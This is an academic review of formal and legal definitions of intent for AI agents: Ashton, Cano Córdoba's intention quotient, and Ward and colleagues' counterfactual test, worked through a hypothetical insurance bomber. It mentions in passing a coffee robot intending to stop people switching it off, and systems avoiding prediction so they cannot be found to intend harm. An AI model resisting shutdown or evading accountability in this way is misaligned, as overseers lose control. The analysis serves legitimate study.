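Ashton works mainly from English law and adopts the idea behind the 1993 wording. He prefers legal sources to psychology or ethics because a programmer whose test of intent resembles the courts' is more likely to avoid legal trouble. He is also wary of computer scientists imposing their own idea of intent on everyone else.

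Ashton lists twelve requirements for a definition of intent. Five concern the agent's control over a result. The agent must be at least potentially aware of the result, be free to act otherwise, do something, be able to cause the result by that action, and foresee that the action might cause it. For example, a spectator at a football match cannot intend her team to win unless she thinks she can affect the score.

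A result can be directly intended however unlikely it is, as long as it is foreseeable. The necessary means to an intended result are also directly intended. Side-effects can be obliquely intended if they are extremely likely.

The other four concern time and point of view. An agent intends a future act only if it is committed to it. Intent depends on the probabilities and causes the agent believes in, not the true ones. A court must ask what the agent intended when it acted, not what it came to intend later. Intent does not depend on whether the agent succeeded.

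Together these mean that a failed or impossible plan can still reveal intent. Ashton imagines that undercover police have sold the bomber a fake bomb. It could never have exploded, but he thought it might, so his intentions are the same as if it had been real. This matches the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, under which a person in England can be guilty of attempting an impossible crime. By the same reasoning, an algorithm can have intent even if its model of the world is badly mistaken.

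### The definitions clause by clause

Ashton's central definition says that an agent *directly* intends a result x by doing a if it meets four conditions:

1. Free agency: the agent could have done something else.
2. Knowledge: the agent can observe or infer whether x has happened.
3. Foreseeable causality: by the agent's own estimate, a could cause x.
4. Aim: either the agent aims at x or desires it (explicit aim), or it had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause x (implicit aim).

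A further definition brings in the means. An agent directly intends x by doing a if all of the following hold:

1. It directly intends some other result y through a course of action.
2. Doing a causes x.
3. Doing a is part of that course of action.
4. x is necessary for y.

An agent *obliquely* intends x by doing a if it meets two conditions:

1. There is some result y that it intends by doing a.
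2. By its own estimate, either a is almost certain to cause x as well, or x is almost certain to follow if a succeeds in bringing about y.

The bomber directly intends to collect the insurance, because that is his aim, and the explosion is his means. In the certain version, planting the bomb is almost certain to kill the passengers. In the long-shot version, planting it is not almost certain to kill them, but an explosion would be, and he intends the explosion. He therefore obliquely intends the deaths in both versions, as he does under the 1993 wording.

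The clause on implicit aim undermines this result. By his own estimate, the bomber could have made the deaths less likely by staying at home. The deaths therefore meet every condition for *direct* intent, even when the bomb has only a 1% chance of working, and the definition of oblique intent becomes redundant. The clause also applies to people who have done nothing wrong. Under this definition, a woman who drives to work directly intends to hit a pedestrian, because she knows there is a tiny chance that she will and she could have stayed at home.

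Ashton asks whether the clause is too strong and defends it as a description of what courts do. If a sane person aims a loaded gun at someone's head and fires, a court will conclude that he meant to harm the victim, whatever he says. But the court treats his choice as evidence of his aim, which other evidence could outweigh, whereas Ashton's clause makes the choice sufficient for intent. He recognises that a vehicle that avoided every foreseeable harm might never leave the garage, and suggests balancing the rule against the vehicle's task, but his definition doesn't include that balance.

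The definition of means also depends on how we read "necessary". If it only requires that y never happens without x, then the deaths count as a means, since the bomber is never paid unless the passengers die. To exclude them, we have to read "necessary" as requiring that y causally depends on x. The payout causally depends on the explosion but not on the deaths.

Ashton adds a definition of *ulterior* intent, for things an agent will do later. An agent has ulterior intent for x if it foresees a situation in which it would do a intending x, and is already committed to doing a if that situation arises. This is hard to prove of a person, but a program that no longer learns is arguably committed to all its responses from the day its owner switches it on. Ashton notes the awkward implication that a program with a harmful response to some rare situation might be committing a crime long before that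 situation arises.

### Adding oblique intent to the counterfactual definitions

In his second paper, Ashton avoids the problem with implicit aim by borrowing definitions of direct intent from Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues and from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Under these definitions, intent depends on whether the agent would still have acted if its action made no difference to the outcome. He then adds a test for side-effects.

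Let G be an outcome that the agent directly intends by doing a. Let S be a possible side-effect that involves none of the variables in G, and let C be a threshold between 0 and 1. The agent obliquely intends S if either of these holds:

(a) P(S if it does a) > C

(b) P(S and G if it does a) / P(G if it does a) > C

Condition (a) concerns how likely the side-effect is given the action, and condition (b) concerns how likely it is given that the action also achieves its aim. Both use the agent's own probabilities. Ashton's version for influence diagrams makes the same two comparisons, but for a whole policy.

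In the certain version, the deaths have a probability of 1 if the bomber plants the bomb, so they meet condition (a) for any threshold. In the long-shot version, the deaths and the payout each have a probability of only 0.01, but they always occur together. The ratio in (b) is therefore 0.01 / 0.01 = 1, and the bomber still obliquely intends the deaths. Ashton reaches the same conclusion for a bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding.

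Neither condition contains a utility, so how much the bomber minds the deaths doesn't affect whether he obliquely intends them. If their value to him were -50 instead of -5, planting the bomb in the certain version would be worth 100 - 0.5 - 50 = 49.5, so he would still plant it and still obliquely intend the deaths. If he enjoyed killing and valued the deaths at +5, they would become part of his reason for acting, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition would count them as *directly* intended.

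Ashton's first paper requires the action or the intended result to *cause* the side-effect, but his probabilistic formulas require only that the side-effect be likely. If the model has a variable for the sunrise, and the bomber is sure the sun will rise, the formulas imply that he obliquely intends the sunrise. Now suppose the long-shot bomb can explode only if the airport scanner misses it. Given that the bomber gets his money, the scanner certainly missed the bomb, so by condition (b) he obliquely intends the scanner to fail. Restoring the causal requirement would remove both results.

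The threshold also causes a problem for systems that act many times. Ashton observes, in discussing recklessness, that automation can turn a tiny chance of harm into a high chance of at least one harm. If each trip by a fleet of cars has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, the chance of at least one death over ten million trips is about 99.995%. The chance of a death on any single trip is far below any sensible threshold, but if we apply condition (a) to the policy that governs all the trips, the fleet obliquely intends that somebody will die.

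### What a prosecutor no longer has to prove

The main argument for counting foreseen side-effects as intended is that otherwise an algorithm could avoid a finding of intent simply because its objective was narrow. Suppose a company trains a robot to maximise insurance payouts and gives passengers' lives no weight in its objective. The robot predicts that bombing an aircraft will bring in money and kill everyone on board. If intent covers only ends and means, the robot does not intend to kill the passengers, because the designer left them out of the objective. Ashton's definition counts their deaths as intended because the robot predicted them.

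Another advantage is that a court may not have to identify the algorithm's aim, which can be hard to establish if it was learned. For a side-effect that is almost certain to follow from the action, Ashton requires only that the algorithm intended *something* by acting. The court can then concentrate on what the algorithm predicted, which may be easier to discover than in a human case. Ashton quotes a trial judge who told a jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look into his mind, but an expert with access to an algorithm might be able to inspect it in roughly that way. The algorithm could also apply the test to its own plans and reject any with a forbidden side-effect.

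This advantage disappears when an act is unlikely to cause the harm. Suppose a different bomber puts the same unreliable bomb on the same aircraft, but plans to demand a ransom for revealing where it is. If his plan succeeds, the airline finds the bomb and everyone lives. He exposes the passengers to the same 1% risk of death as the insurance bomber does, but does not obliquely intend their deaths. To distinguish the two, a court has to know what each was trying to achieve.

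Foresight is also the wrong test in some areas of law. According to work on private law that Ashton cites, certain economic wrongs require proof of purpose because ordinary business would otherwise be unlawful. A pricing algorithm that undercuts a rival may predict with near certainty that the rival will lose customers, and so obliquely intend the loss. If oblique intent were enough for liability, most successful competitors would be liable.

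### The surgeon and the burning house

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, a robotic surgeon whose patient dies did not intend the death, because it operated to save the patient's life. A definition that relies on foresight reaches this result less reliably. If the patient has a 90% chance of dying in the operation, the robot obliquely intends the death under a threshold of 0.85 but not under one of 0.95. If the chance is 99.9%, the robot obliquely intends the death under almost any threshold, even though the patient was certain to die without surgery.

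Smith's proposed exception, that people do not intend what they are trying to avoid, would deal with this. Ashton mentions the exception in his first paper but doesn't include it in his definition of oblique intent there. The definition in his second paper has a similar restriction, which is that the side-effect must not involve any variable in the intended outcome. If the surgeon intends the patient to live, the patient's death is another value of the same variable, so the surgeon can't obliquely intend it. For the same reason, the father doesn't obliquely intend his daughter's death when he throws her from the attic to save her life.

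However, the court has to know what the agent was trying to do in order to apply the exception, and the definition was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. The exception also depends on how the modeller divides the world into variables. If "dies in the fire" and "dies from the fall" are separate variables, the father directly intends that his daughter not die in the fire and obliquely intends that she die from the fall.

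Injuries raise a similar difficulty, because the father may know that the fall will break his daughter's bones even if she survives. It is hard to say his specific purpose was to avoid broken bones, since he accepted them in order to get her out. Neither Ashton's version of the exception nor the Law Commission's proviso clearly covers such injuries, yet in England an intention to cause serious injury is enough for murder if she dies.

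The alternative is to leave the definition broad and excuse the father in some other way. Smith thought this was perhaps the best answer, because a man who throws a child out of an attic should be guilty of murder unless he has a very good reason, and necessity is one. The Law Commission disagreed. It described an oil worker who jumped from a burning rig although his training had taught him that the fall would almost certainly kill him. He survived, and nobody would say that he had intended to die. If someone else had pushed him to give him that slim chance of survival, the law would risk disrepute by forcing a jury to find that the person who pushed him intended to kill him, and only then allowing a defence.

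The Commission did not want its proviso to excuse everyone with a good motive. It tested the wording on the case of an undercover officer who had agreed to carry heroin through customs in Hong Kong to expose a drug ring. He was not trying to avoid carrying the heroin, so he still intended to carry it. Designers of algorithms face a similar choice. They can build the exception into the test of intent, or keep the test simple and add a separate check for whether the harm was justified. With the second approach, the surgeon would be recorded as having intended the patient's death and as having been right to operate.

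### What people call intentional

Ordinary speech gives the legal approach some support. According to Bridewell, Malle and Knobe found that people expect someone who acts intentionally to be aware of what they are doing. He gives the example of Amelia, who means to donate an old coat and takes a box to a donation centre, not knowing that her mother has already put the coat in it. She donates the coat, but not intentionally. This suggests that awareness is necessary for acting intentionally, but not that it is sufficient.

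In a 2003 experiment, Joshua Knobe tested whether people judge foreseen side-effects to be intentional. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story about the chairman of a company. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make money. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. Of the people who read this version, 82% said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. The second version replaced "harm" with "help", and only 23% of its readers said that he had helped the environment intentionally. In 2018 the Many Labs 2 project, in which laboratories around the world repeated 28 psychology experiments, found the same asymmetry with several thousand participants.

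The chairman has the same foresight and the same indifference in both stories, so a test of foresight alone gives the same answer for both. On Ashton's definition, he obliquely intends the help as much as the harm. People's answers evidently depend on whether the side-effect is bad. This matters little to a criminal court, which considers only harms, but it matters more if we want an algorithm's reported intentions to match the ones people would attribute to it.

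Knobe asked whether the chairman acted *intentionally*, not what he intended, and on Bratman's view a person can do something intentionally without intending it. The experiment therefore supports blaming the bomber more strongly than it supports calling the deaths part of his aim.

### Systems that predict nothing

Ashton's definitions all require the agent's own estimate of what its action will cause, which some algorithms do not make. A model-free reinforcement learner learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It does not predict what will happen between the action and the reward. Ashton notes that such programs have played games better than any human.

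Suppose the robot that carries the bag onto the aircraft is a model-free learner, trained in a simulator where bombing an aircraft earned money and deaths carried a small penalty. Its learned value for planting the bomb is 94.5, which already includes the penalty. The robot has no separate representation of the deaths or the payout, so it foresees neither, and it does not obliquely intend the deaths. Ashton suggests that these learners plan implicitly, because rewards from later situations feed back into the values of earlier ones. That may be enough to say that the robot has an aim, but it doesn't show which side-effects the robot expects.

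This gives developers a perverse incentive to build systems that don't predict their side-effects, because a system can intend only the side-effects it predicts. Ashton also raises the possibility that an algorithm could learn to misjudge probabilities in a way that keeps it from intending crimes. For people, the doctrine of wilful blindness partly addresses this problem by sometimes treating those who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. A court might apply the doctrine to a developer who chose a model-free learner to avoid creating a record of predicted side-effects. It is less clear how to apply it to a learner that never had a choice about what to predict.

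A court could instead ask what the system *should* have foreseen. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues for judging AI systems by what a reasonable person would have done or understood, partly because it is hard to define intent in terms of a network's weights. She gives the example of a Canadian tribunal that held an airline to false information from its chatbot. The tribunal did not need to establish the chatbot's intent, because customers could reasonably believe the information.

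A reasonable-robot standard works well for contracts and negligence, where the law already uses a reasonableness standard, but it would not establish whether a robot intended to kill. In a 1961 case, the House of Lords judged a murder defendant by what a reasonable person would have foreseen. That decision, which Parliament later reversed, brought intention too close to gross negligence. A reasonable-robot standard for intent would do the same, since a robot that foresaw nothing would count as intending whatever a reasonable robot would have foreseen.

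## Measuring intent from a policy's probabilities

Ashton's definitions require the agent's own predictions, but some algorithms make none. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) instead look at behaviour, comparing how well an agent's policy serves an outcome with how well the other policies it could have followed would serve it. Their method is meant for investigations after an accident, when the investigator has the agent's software but doesn't know what the agent was trying to do.

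They model the situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the possible states of the world, the agent's actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. Earlier states and actions don't affect these probabilities.

### Agency and the intention quotient

Following Rao and Georgeff, Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat an intention as a set of states that the agent is committed to reaching. An agent that knew its environment perfectly would choose a policy that maximizes its chance of reaching those states. Under their basic definition, a policy therefore shows evidence of intent only if no other policy makes the outcome more likely.

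Real agents rarely do this well. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that revises the method, gives three reasons: training may stop too early, the agent may be balancing several goals, or it may have learned in a slightly different environment. The method therefore replaces the yes-or-no test with two numbers.

For a given state, let Pmax be the highest probability of the outcome that any policy can achieve from there, Pmin the lowest, and Pπ the probability under the agent's own policy. Then:

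Scope of agency: σ = Pmax − Pmin

Intention quotient: ρ = (Pπ − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

The scope of agency is how much the agent could change the probability of the outcome. The quotient is 1 if the agent's policy pursues the outcome as effectively as any policy could, and 0 if it avoids the outcome as effectively as any policy could. If the agent cannot change the probability, as with the sunrise, the scope of agency is 0 and the quotient is undefined.

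The thesis proves that an agent's quotient for avoiding an outcome is 1 minus its quotient for reaching it. This gives the right result for the robotic surgeon whose patient has a 90% chance of dying in the operation and is certain to die without it. Operating makes death as unlikely as the robot can make it, so the robot's quotient is 0 for the patient's death and 1 for survival. Its agency is only 0.1, so this is weak evidence that it intends the patient to survive. The quotient also gives the right result for the woman driving to work, who counts as intending to hit a pedestrian under Ashton's implicit aim clause. Her quotient for hitting one is close to 0, because she could have made a collision far more likely by aiming at someone.

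### Thresholds and counterfactual scenarios

An accident usually follows from a series of decisions, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues calculate both numbers for every state in the trace, the sequence of states that led to the accident. The agency of a trace is the average agency of its states. The quotient of a trace is also an average, but states where the agent had more agency count for more.

The investigator chooses a minimum for agency and two thresholds for the quotient. If agency reaches its minimum, a quotient at or above the upper threshold is evidence of intent, and one at or below the lower threshold is evidence of no intent. Anything else is inconclusive. Cano Córdoba suggests matching the thresholds to the standard of proof, which is stricter in a criminal trial than in most civil cases.

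When the evidence is inconclusive, the investigator adds counterfactual scenarios, which are similar traces in slightly different circumstances. An expert can propose them, or a computer can generate them by varying chosen features of the model or by searching for states close to the originals. In the thesis, the computer keeps the main sequence of events and changes only the background. For example, a car and a pedestrian move exactly as before, but the road is dry. The computer then recalculates the probabilities at each point.

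Each scenario must be possible in the model and still end in the event under investigation. The computer adds scenarios in batches until the averages cross the thresholds or it reaches a limit.

### Three drivers

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing. A parked truck had hidden the pedestrian, and part of the road was slippery. The car could brake, accelerate or coast, and its top speed was 5 metres per second. The MDP had about 120,000 states. They compared the driver only with policies that do not stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. They set the minimum agency at 0.5 and the thresholds for the quotient at 0.25 and 0.75, which the thesis calls "reasonable arbitrary choices".

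In the original trace, the driver's quotient was 0.73 but its agency was only 0.18, so the result was inconclusive. Twenty extra scenarios varied how slippery the road was, where it was slippery, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. With these added, the quotient averaged 0.84 and agency 0.50, which was just enough to count as evidence of intent. The analysis took about five minutes on an ordinary processor.

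They also compared this driver with two others. The thesis explains how each was programmed:

| Driver's programming | Scenarios examined | Quotient | Agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intent |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Inconclusive |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of no intent |

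Here a graded measure is more informative than a yes-or-no answer. Cano Córdoba suggests that an intermediate quotient can indicate recklessness or negligence. The reasoning is that a reckless driver behaves the same wherever the pedestrian is, while a malicious one waits until the pedestrian is vulnerable. But a driver that wants to hit the pedestrian and also has other goals might get an intermediate quotient too.

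The results match the way he designed the drivers, which shows that the method can work but not that it agrees with human judgement. He says a proper validation would compare the scores with people's opinions of what different agents intended. The published formula for a collision also seems to contain a slip, because it only requires the car and pedestrian to be within 5 metres of each other along the road *or* across it. Read literally, this would count many cars far from the pedestrian as collisions.

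### The money and the deaths score the same

In the version where outcomes are certain, when the bomber makes his decision, planting the bomb gives the explosion, the payout and the deaths a probability of 1 each, and staying at home gives them 0. His agency and quotient are therefore both 1 for each outcome.

In the long-shot version, planting the bomb gives the deaths and the money each a probability of 0.01. The bomber's quotient is still 1, because nothing else he could do would make either more likely, but his agency is only 0.01. By the case study's thresholds, the evidence is inconclusive even for the money. An investigator could add scenarios with a more reliable bomb. The bomber would plant it in those too, so for both results his agency would rise and his quotient would stay at 1.

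The payout and the deaths have the same probability under every policy, so they have the same Pmax, Pmin and Pπ, and therefore the same agency and quotient. Whatever thresholds are chosen, the measure by itself cannot distinguish an aim from a side-effect that always accompanies it.

To tell them apart, we need scenarios in which one can happen without the other. The table shows what the insurance bomber would do in four scenarios where the bomb always works, using the same payoffs as before:

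| Scenario | What he does | Quotient for the payout | Quotient for the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aircraft, insurer pays | Plants the bomb | 1 | 1 |
| Empty aircraft, insurer pays | Plants the bomb | 1 | Undefined |
| Full aircraft, insurance has lapsed | Stays at home | Undefined | 0 |
| Choice between a full aircraft and an empty one, both insured | Bombs the empty one | 1 | 0 |

The empty aircraft is good evidence that he wants the money. Someone who only wanted to kill the passengers would stay at home, and his quotient for the payout would be 0. But this scenario doesn't lower the insurance bomber's quotient for the deaths, because nobody is on board. If we combine it with the original scenario and leave out the undefined value, his quotient for the deaths is still 1 and his average agency is 0.5. By the case study's thresholds, these values are evidence that he intended to kill.

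His quotient for the deaths falls only in scenarios where he could kill people but has no financial reason to, as in the last two rows. Ward and colleagues separate the two results more directly by fixing an outcome in the model and checking whether the agent's policy changes.

The published procedure requires each scenario to end in the event under investigation, so an investigator looking into the deaths would not get the scenario with the empty aircraft. The scenario with the lapsed insurance is allowed, because the passengers can still die. Adding one such scenario to the original lowers the average quotient for the deaths to 0.5, which is inconclusive. Adding three lowers it to 0.25, which is evidence that he did not intend to kill. The result depends on how many scenarios of each kind the investigator includes, and the method has no rule for choosing these numbers.

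Averaging over a trace causes another problem. Once the bomb is on board, the bomber can do nothing more, so his agency is 0 from then on. If the trace consists of his decision, the flight and the explosion, his average agency in the certain version is only one third, and the evidence becomes inconclusive. Dividing the flight into more states lowers the average further. It would be better to include only the states in which he still had a choice.

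The set of policies used for comparison matters as much here as the reference set does in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Suppose the long-shot bomber again passes up the hangar fire, which has a 50% chance of success. His quotient for the payout is then 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and his agency is 0.5. Together, these values count as evidence that he did *not* intend to collect the insurance. If the investigator excludes the hangar fire from the comparison, the quotient returns to 1.

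### What the investigator has to know

This measure can be calculated from the agent's policy and the MDP, without the agent's utilities, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition requires. The probabilities come from probabilistic model checking, an automated technique for calculating how likely a system is to satisfy a stated property. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the model, but models grow quickly with the number of variables. For larger models, Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities statistically, which takes less computation but is less precise. If the agent is a neural network, someone must first translate the relevant part of its behaviour into a policy in the MDP.

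The method also assumes that the MDP is correct and includes everything relevant to the case, and the basic definition assumes that the agent knows all this. The thresholds allow for some ignorance, but the measure doesn't represent what the agent believes. Suppose a porter carries the bomber's bag on board without knowing what is in it. In the certain version, no policy would make the explosion more likely, so his quotient for it is 1. The measure can also miss intent. If undercover police have sold the bomber a fake bomb, a correct model gives him no agency over the explosion, although he is trying to cause one.

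Cano Córdoba describes a similar case in which a self-driving car misreads speed limits of 30 as 80. The car appears to speed on purpose in slow areas, but inspecting its beliefs might show that it is trying to drive at the limit. He accepts this as a limitation but argues that, for other road users, the car is functionally equivalent to one that speeds intentionally. That equivalence is a good reason to take the car off the road, but a weaker reason to say it intended to break the law. He claims only to measure evidence of intentional *behaviour*.

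### Later work

The thesis also defines commitment, inspired by Cohen and Levesque. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point in the trace onwards, its quotient stays high whenever the outcome is still achievable and not yet practically guaranteed. Read literally, this definition is too easy to satisfy. If the trace ends with the outcome, we can choose the last state as the starting point, where the condition holds automatically because the outcome has already happened. The porter then counts as committed to the explosion. The definition needs to require that the commitment begin earlier.

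Cano Córdoba leaves the problem of agents with several conflicting intentions to future work. Montese (2026) takes up a related problem in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, a short account of a doctoral project. The paper describes a first step towards extracting an agent's priorities from its observed behaviour. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) also treat intent as a matter of degree in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*. They argue that users lack a standard way to detect how far an AI system functions like an intentional actor.

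Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026), in *The structure of intentional action*, propose a measure that uses only records of an agent's actions and surroundings. Drawing on neuroscience, they expect intentional action to have five features:

- Conflict: the agent's surroundings leave it uncertain what the agent will do.
- Control: the agent acts as it does despite events that made the action less likely.
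- Memory: its past actions help to predict the next one.
- Endogeny: no single event around it predicts the next action.
- Complexity: events predict the action better in combination than separately.

Each feature has a formula from information theory. Conflict, for example, is the entropy of the next action given current events, which measures how uncertain the action remains once those events are known. Pandžić and colleagues have not yet tested the account, but they expect an agent that plans with a model of its environment to score highest on memory, endogeny and complexity, followed by a model-free learner and then an agent that acts by reflex.

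Their account concerns whether an action is intentional and does little to identify what the agent is aiming at. It would give planting the bomb a set of scores without showing whether the bomber was aiming at the money or the deaths. The measure of conflict also seems to give resolute agents lower scores. If current events fully determine what an agent does, the entropy is zero, so a bomber who always plants his bomb when he has the chance would score lower than one who sometimes loses his nerve.

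## Ward and colleagues: testing what a trained system intends

The intention quotient cannot distinguish the insurance money from the passengers' deaths. Ward and colleagues separate them by asking whether the bomber would still have acted if one of the two outcomes had been guaranteed anyway.

Ward and colleagues adapted this idea from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Their definition identifies the particular outcomes an agent intends, whereas the earlier one mainly identified variables. They also added a version that relies only on behaviour, because nobody can directly read the probabilities and utilities of a trained neural network.

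### One outcome, several reasons, random settings

Ward and colleagues build their definition in three steps. In the first, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been at least as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. The bomber intends the payout because staying at home with a guaranteed payout is at least as good for him as planting the bomb.

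This version also counts the means to a goal as intended. A robot sent to fetch coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it finishes. If any of these steps were guaranteed, the robot could skip it, so the robot intends all of them, including staying switched on. But the result depends on which alternatives we consider. Beans don't turn into coffee by themselves, so guaranteeing them does not make doing nothing any better. To show that the robot intends to get beans, we have to compare its plan with one that skips only that step.

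The second step deals with agents that have several reasons for acting. Like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Ward and colleagues let an intended outcome be one of a set of outcomes that together motivate the action, and this set must be as small as possible. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these alone would be enough to make her give. She intends all three. Donating also signs her up for the charity's newsletter, but she does not intend to receive it, because it is not one of her reasons for giving.

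The last step concerns chance. A spy in an enemy navy wants to send its submarines into a minefield, which may lie to the east or west. He intends them to go whichever way the mines lie. But his signal sometimes fails to arrive, and a submarine then picks a direction at random. If it happens to sail into the mines, he did not intentionally cause that, because it would have gone that way whatever he signalled.

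Ward and colleagues therefore define intentions relative to settings, where a setting is one way that everything left to chance could turn out. To test for an intention, they guarantee the outcome only in a chosen set of settings, which they keep as small as possible.

### The formal definition

The formal version uses a structural causal influence model, a structural causal model that also marks the agent's decision and its utilities. Arrows into the decision show what the agent observes before it decides. The model has only one decision, although this can be the choice of a whole policy. Ward and colleagues leave models with several decisions to future work.

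A *contextual* intervention fixes a variable in some settings and leaves its equation unchanged in the others, whereas an ordinary intervention fixes it in every setting. Let π be the agent's policy and REF(π) the reference set of policies it could have followed instead. For each variable in a set Y, choose a set of settings. Let EU(π′; Y as under π) be the expected utility of a policy π′ when each variable in Y takes, in its chosen settings, the value it would have had under π.

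An agent that follows π *intentionally causes* the outcomes of the variables O in setting e if there is a set Y that includes O, with chosen settings for each variable, such that:

(1) e is among the chosen settings for every variable in O

(2) EU(π) ≤ EU(π′; Y as under π) for at least one π′ in REF(π)

(3) no smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies (2)

In the long-shot bomber example, the bomb works in one setting and fails in the other. When it fails, the result is the same as if the bomber had stayed at home, so fixing a result as if he had planted the bomb changes nothing. The calculation is therefore the same as under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. With the payout fixed, doing nothing is worth 1 and planting the bomb is worth 0.45. He intentionally causes the payout and the explosion in the setting where the bomb works, but he does not intentionally cause the deaths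 in either setting.

Condition (3) has an odd effect when an irrelevant factor varies. Suppose the bomb always works, and there is one chance in a thousand of snow, which affects neither the bomb nor the insurer. If the payout is fixed only in the setting without snow, doing nothing is worth 0.999 × 100 = 99.9, more than the 94.5 the bomber gets for planting the bomb. The snowy setting is therefore unnecessary, and condition (3) removes it. The definition then seems to imply that, if it snows, the bomber collects his money without intentionally causing the payout.

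### Attempts that fail

The long-shot bomb will almost certainly fail. If it does, there is no payout, so the bomber has not intentionally caused one. But he was still trying to get the money, and most courts would want to say he intended to get it.

In an appendix, Ward and colleagues say that their definition meets Ashton's requirement that intent not depend on success. They argue that intent depends on the agent's model of the world, not on the world itself. This is true, but it doesn't show that the definition meets the requirement, because the bomber's own model includes the setting where the bomb fails, and under the definition the payout isn't intended in that setting either.

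The simplest repair is to say that an agent acts *with the intention* of causing an outcome if it would intentionally cause that outcome in at least one setting it thinks possible, even if that setting doesn't occur. The bomber then has the same intention whether or not his bomb explodes. He also has it if undercover police sold him a fake, because he believes there is a setting where it works. The repair also handles the snow, since he intentionally causes the payout in the setting without snow.

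Some of the paper's descriptions seem to need this reading. Ward and colleagues say that a robotic surgeon whose patient dies intended to save the patient. The robot can't have caused the patient's survival in the setting where the patient dies, but in another setting it operates and the patient lives.

### The user who fell asleep

Ward and colleagues find two faults in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's last definition, which covers intending a particular result. It can count an agent as intending something the agent cannot influence, and it can leave out the result the agent was acting for. Both faults come from the condition that the agent intends only the best result it thinks possible.

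Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos. Its user is equally likely to want a comedy or a drama, and the algorithm can work out which from past behaviour. It can show a comedy, a drama or something addictive. The user watches anything addictive and anything that matches their preference. The algorithm scores 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise, so it does equally well by matching the user's taste and by always showing addictive videos.

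Suppose the algorithm always shows addictive videos. Always showing comedies instead is worth only 0.5, because users who want a drama don't watch. If those users were guaranteed to watch too, showing comedies would be worth 1. The algorithm therefore intentionally causes users who want a drama to watch. A comparison with always showing dramas gives the same result for users who want a comedy.

Suppose the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, and that this earns the algorithm more than anything else, though the algorithm cannot make the user fall asleep. On the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends the best possible result, so it intends the app to run while the user sleeps and does not intend the user to watch while awake. The newer definition reverses both results. Guaranteeing that the app runs all night makes no difference when the user was going to sleep anyway, so condition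 (3) removes that setting.

The criticism depends on how the modeller records what happened. If "watches" is a single value covering both awake and sleeping users, the 2018 definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch, which is correct at that level of detail. The faults appear only when falling asleep has its own value. Still, a definition should not fail because the modeller adds a distinction, and the newer definition gives the right answer in both cases.

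It also removes a problem with the 2018 definition, on which a bomber who might be paid either 80 or 100 intends only the 100. If the two amounts are equally likely, planting the bomb is worth 90 - 0.5 - 5 = 84.5. If the payment were guaranteed in only one setting, doing nothing would be worth 40 or 50. If it were guaranteed in both, doing nothing would be worth 90, more than planting the bomb is, so the bomber intentionally causes whichever payment he gets.

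### What the theorems show

The first theorem states that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then in the agent's own model its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome. Roughly, both the decision and the outcome happened, and the outcome would not have happened with a different decision, perhaps with some other facts held fixed. So an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome it believes it cannot influence. This excludes the sunrise, which Cohen and Levesque's definition counted as intended.

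Two more theorems concern the graph of the model, in which an arrow runs from each variable to those that depend on it. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that outcome, to one of its utilities. Conversely, for any graph with such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities makes the outcome intended. Identifying which outcomes an agent does intend therefore requires the equations and probabilities as well as the graph.

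The bomber minds the deaths, so the graph has a path from his decision through the deaths to his utility, and we can't rule out from the graph alone that he intends them. If he were indifferent to the deaths, the graph would have no arrow from them to his utility, and we could tell from the graph alone that he doesn't intend them.

These criteria are the same as those for an *instrumental control incentive*, which Tom Everitt and others introduced in 2021 to describe which variables an agent could gain from controlling. An agent has this incentive if, under every best policy, its expected utility would change if the variable took the value it would have had after some other decision. Ward and colleagues conclude that their notion of intention corresponds to instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. Researchers worry about these goals in AI systems because some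 of them, such as staying switched on, are useful for almost any purpose.

However, intention and an instrumental control incentive can share a graph without being the same. Suppose the bomber plants a bomb that always works, but the passengers' fate is what it would have been had he stayed at home. They live, and his utility rises from 94.5 to 99.5. He would gain from being able to prevent the deaths while still destroying the aircraft, so he has an instrumental control incentive over them, although he does not intend them. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that intention concerns the reasons for the policy an agent chose, while the incentive concerns whether more control would make a difference to the agent.

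### Inferring intent from behaviour

To apply the definition so far, we need to know how the agent represents the world and what it values. The behavioural version needs neither. Ward and colleagues treat the agent as a *policy oracle*, Γ, which gives the policy that the agent would follow in a model and in every altered version of it. They keep the conditions about settings and minimality, but replace the comparison of utilities with a change in policy:

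Γ(model) ≠ Γ(model with Y as under π)

If the agent would do something else once an outcome was guaranteed, it intended that outcome. In the certain version, an investigator could run two simulations, one where the insurer pays whatever the bomber does and one where the passengers die whatever he does. He would stay at home in the first and plant the bomb in the second. The investigator could conclude that he intended the payout but not the deaths, without knowing that he values the payout at 100 and the deaths at -5.

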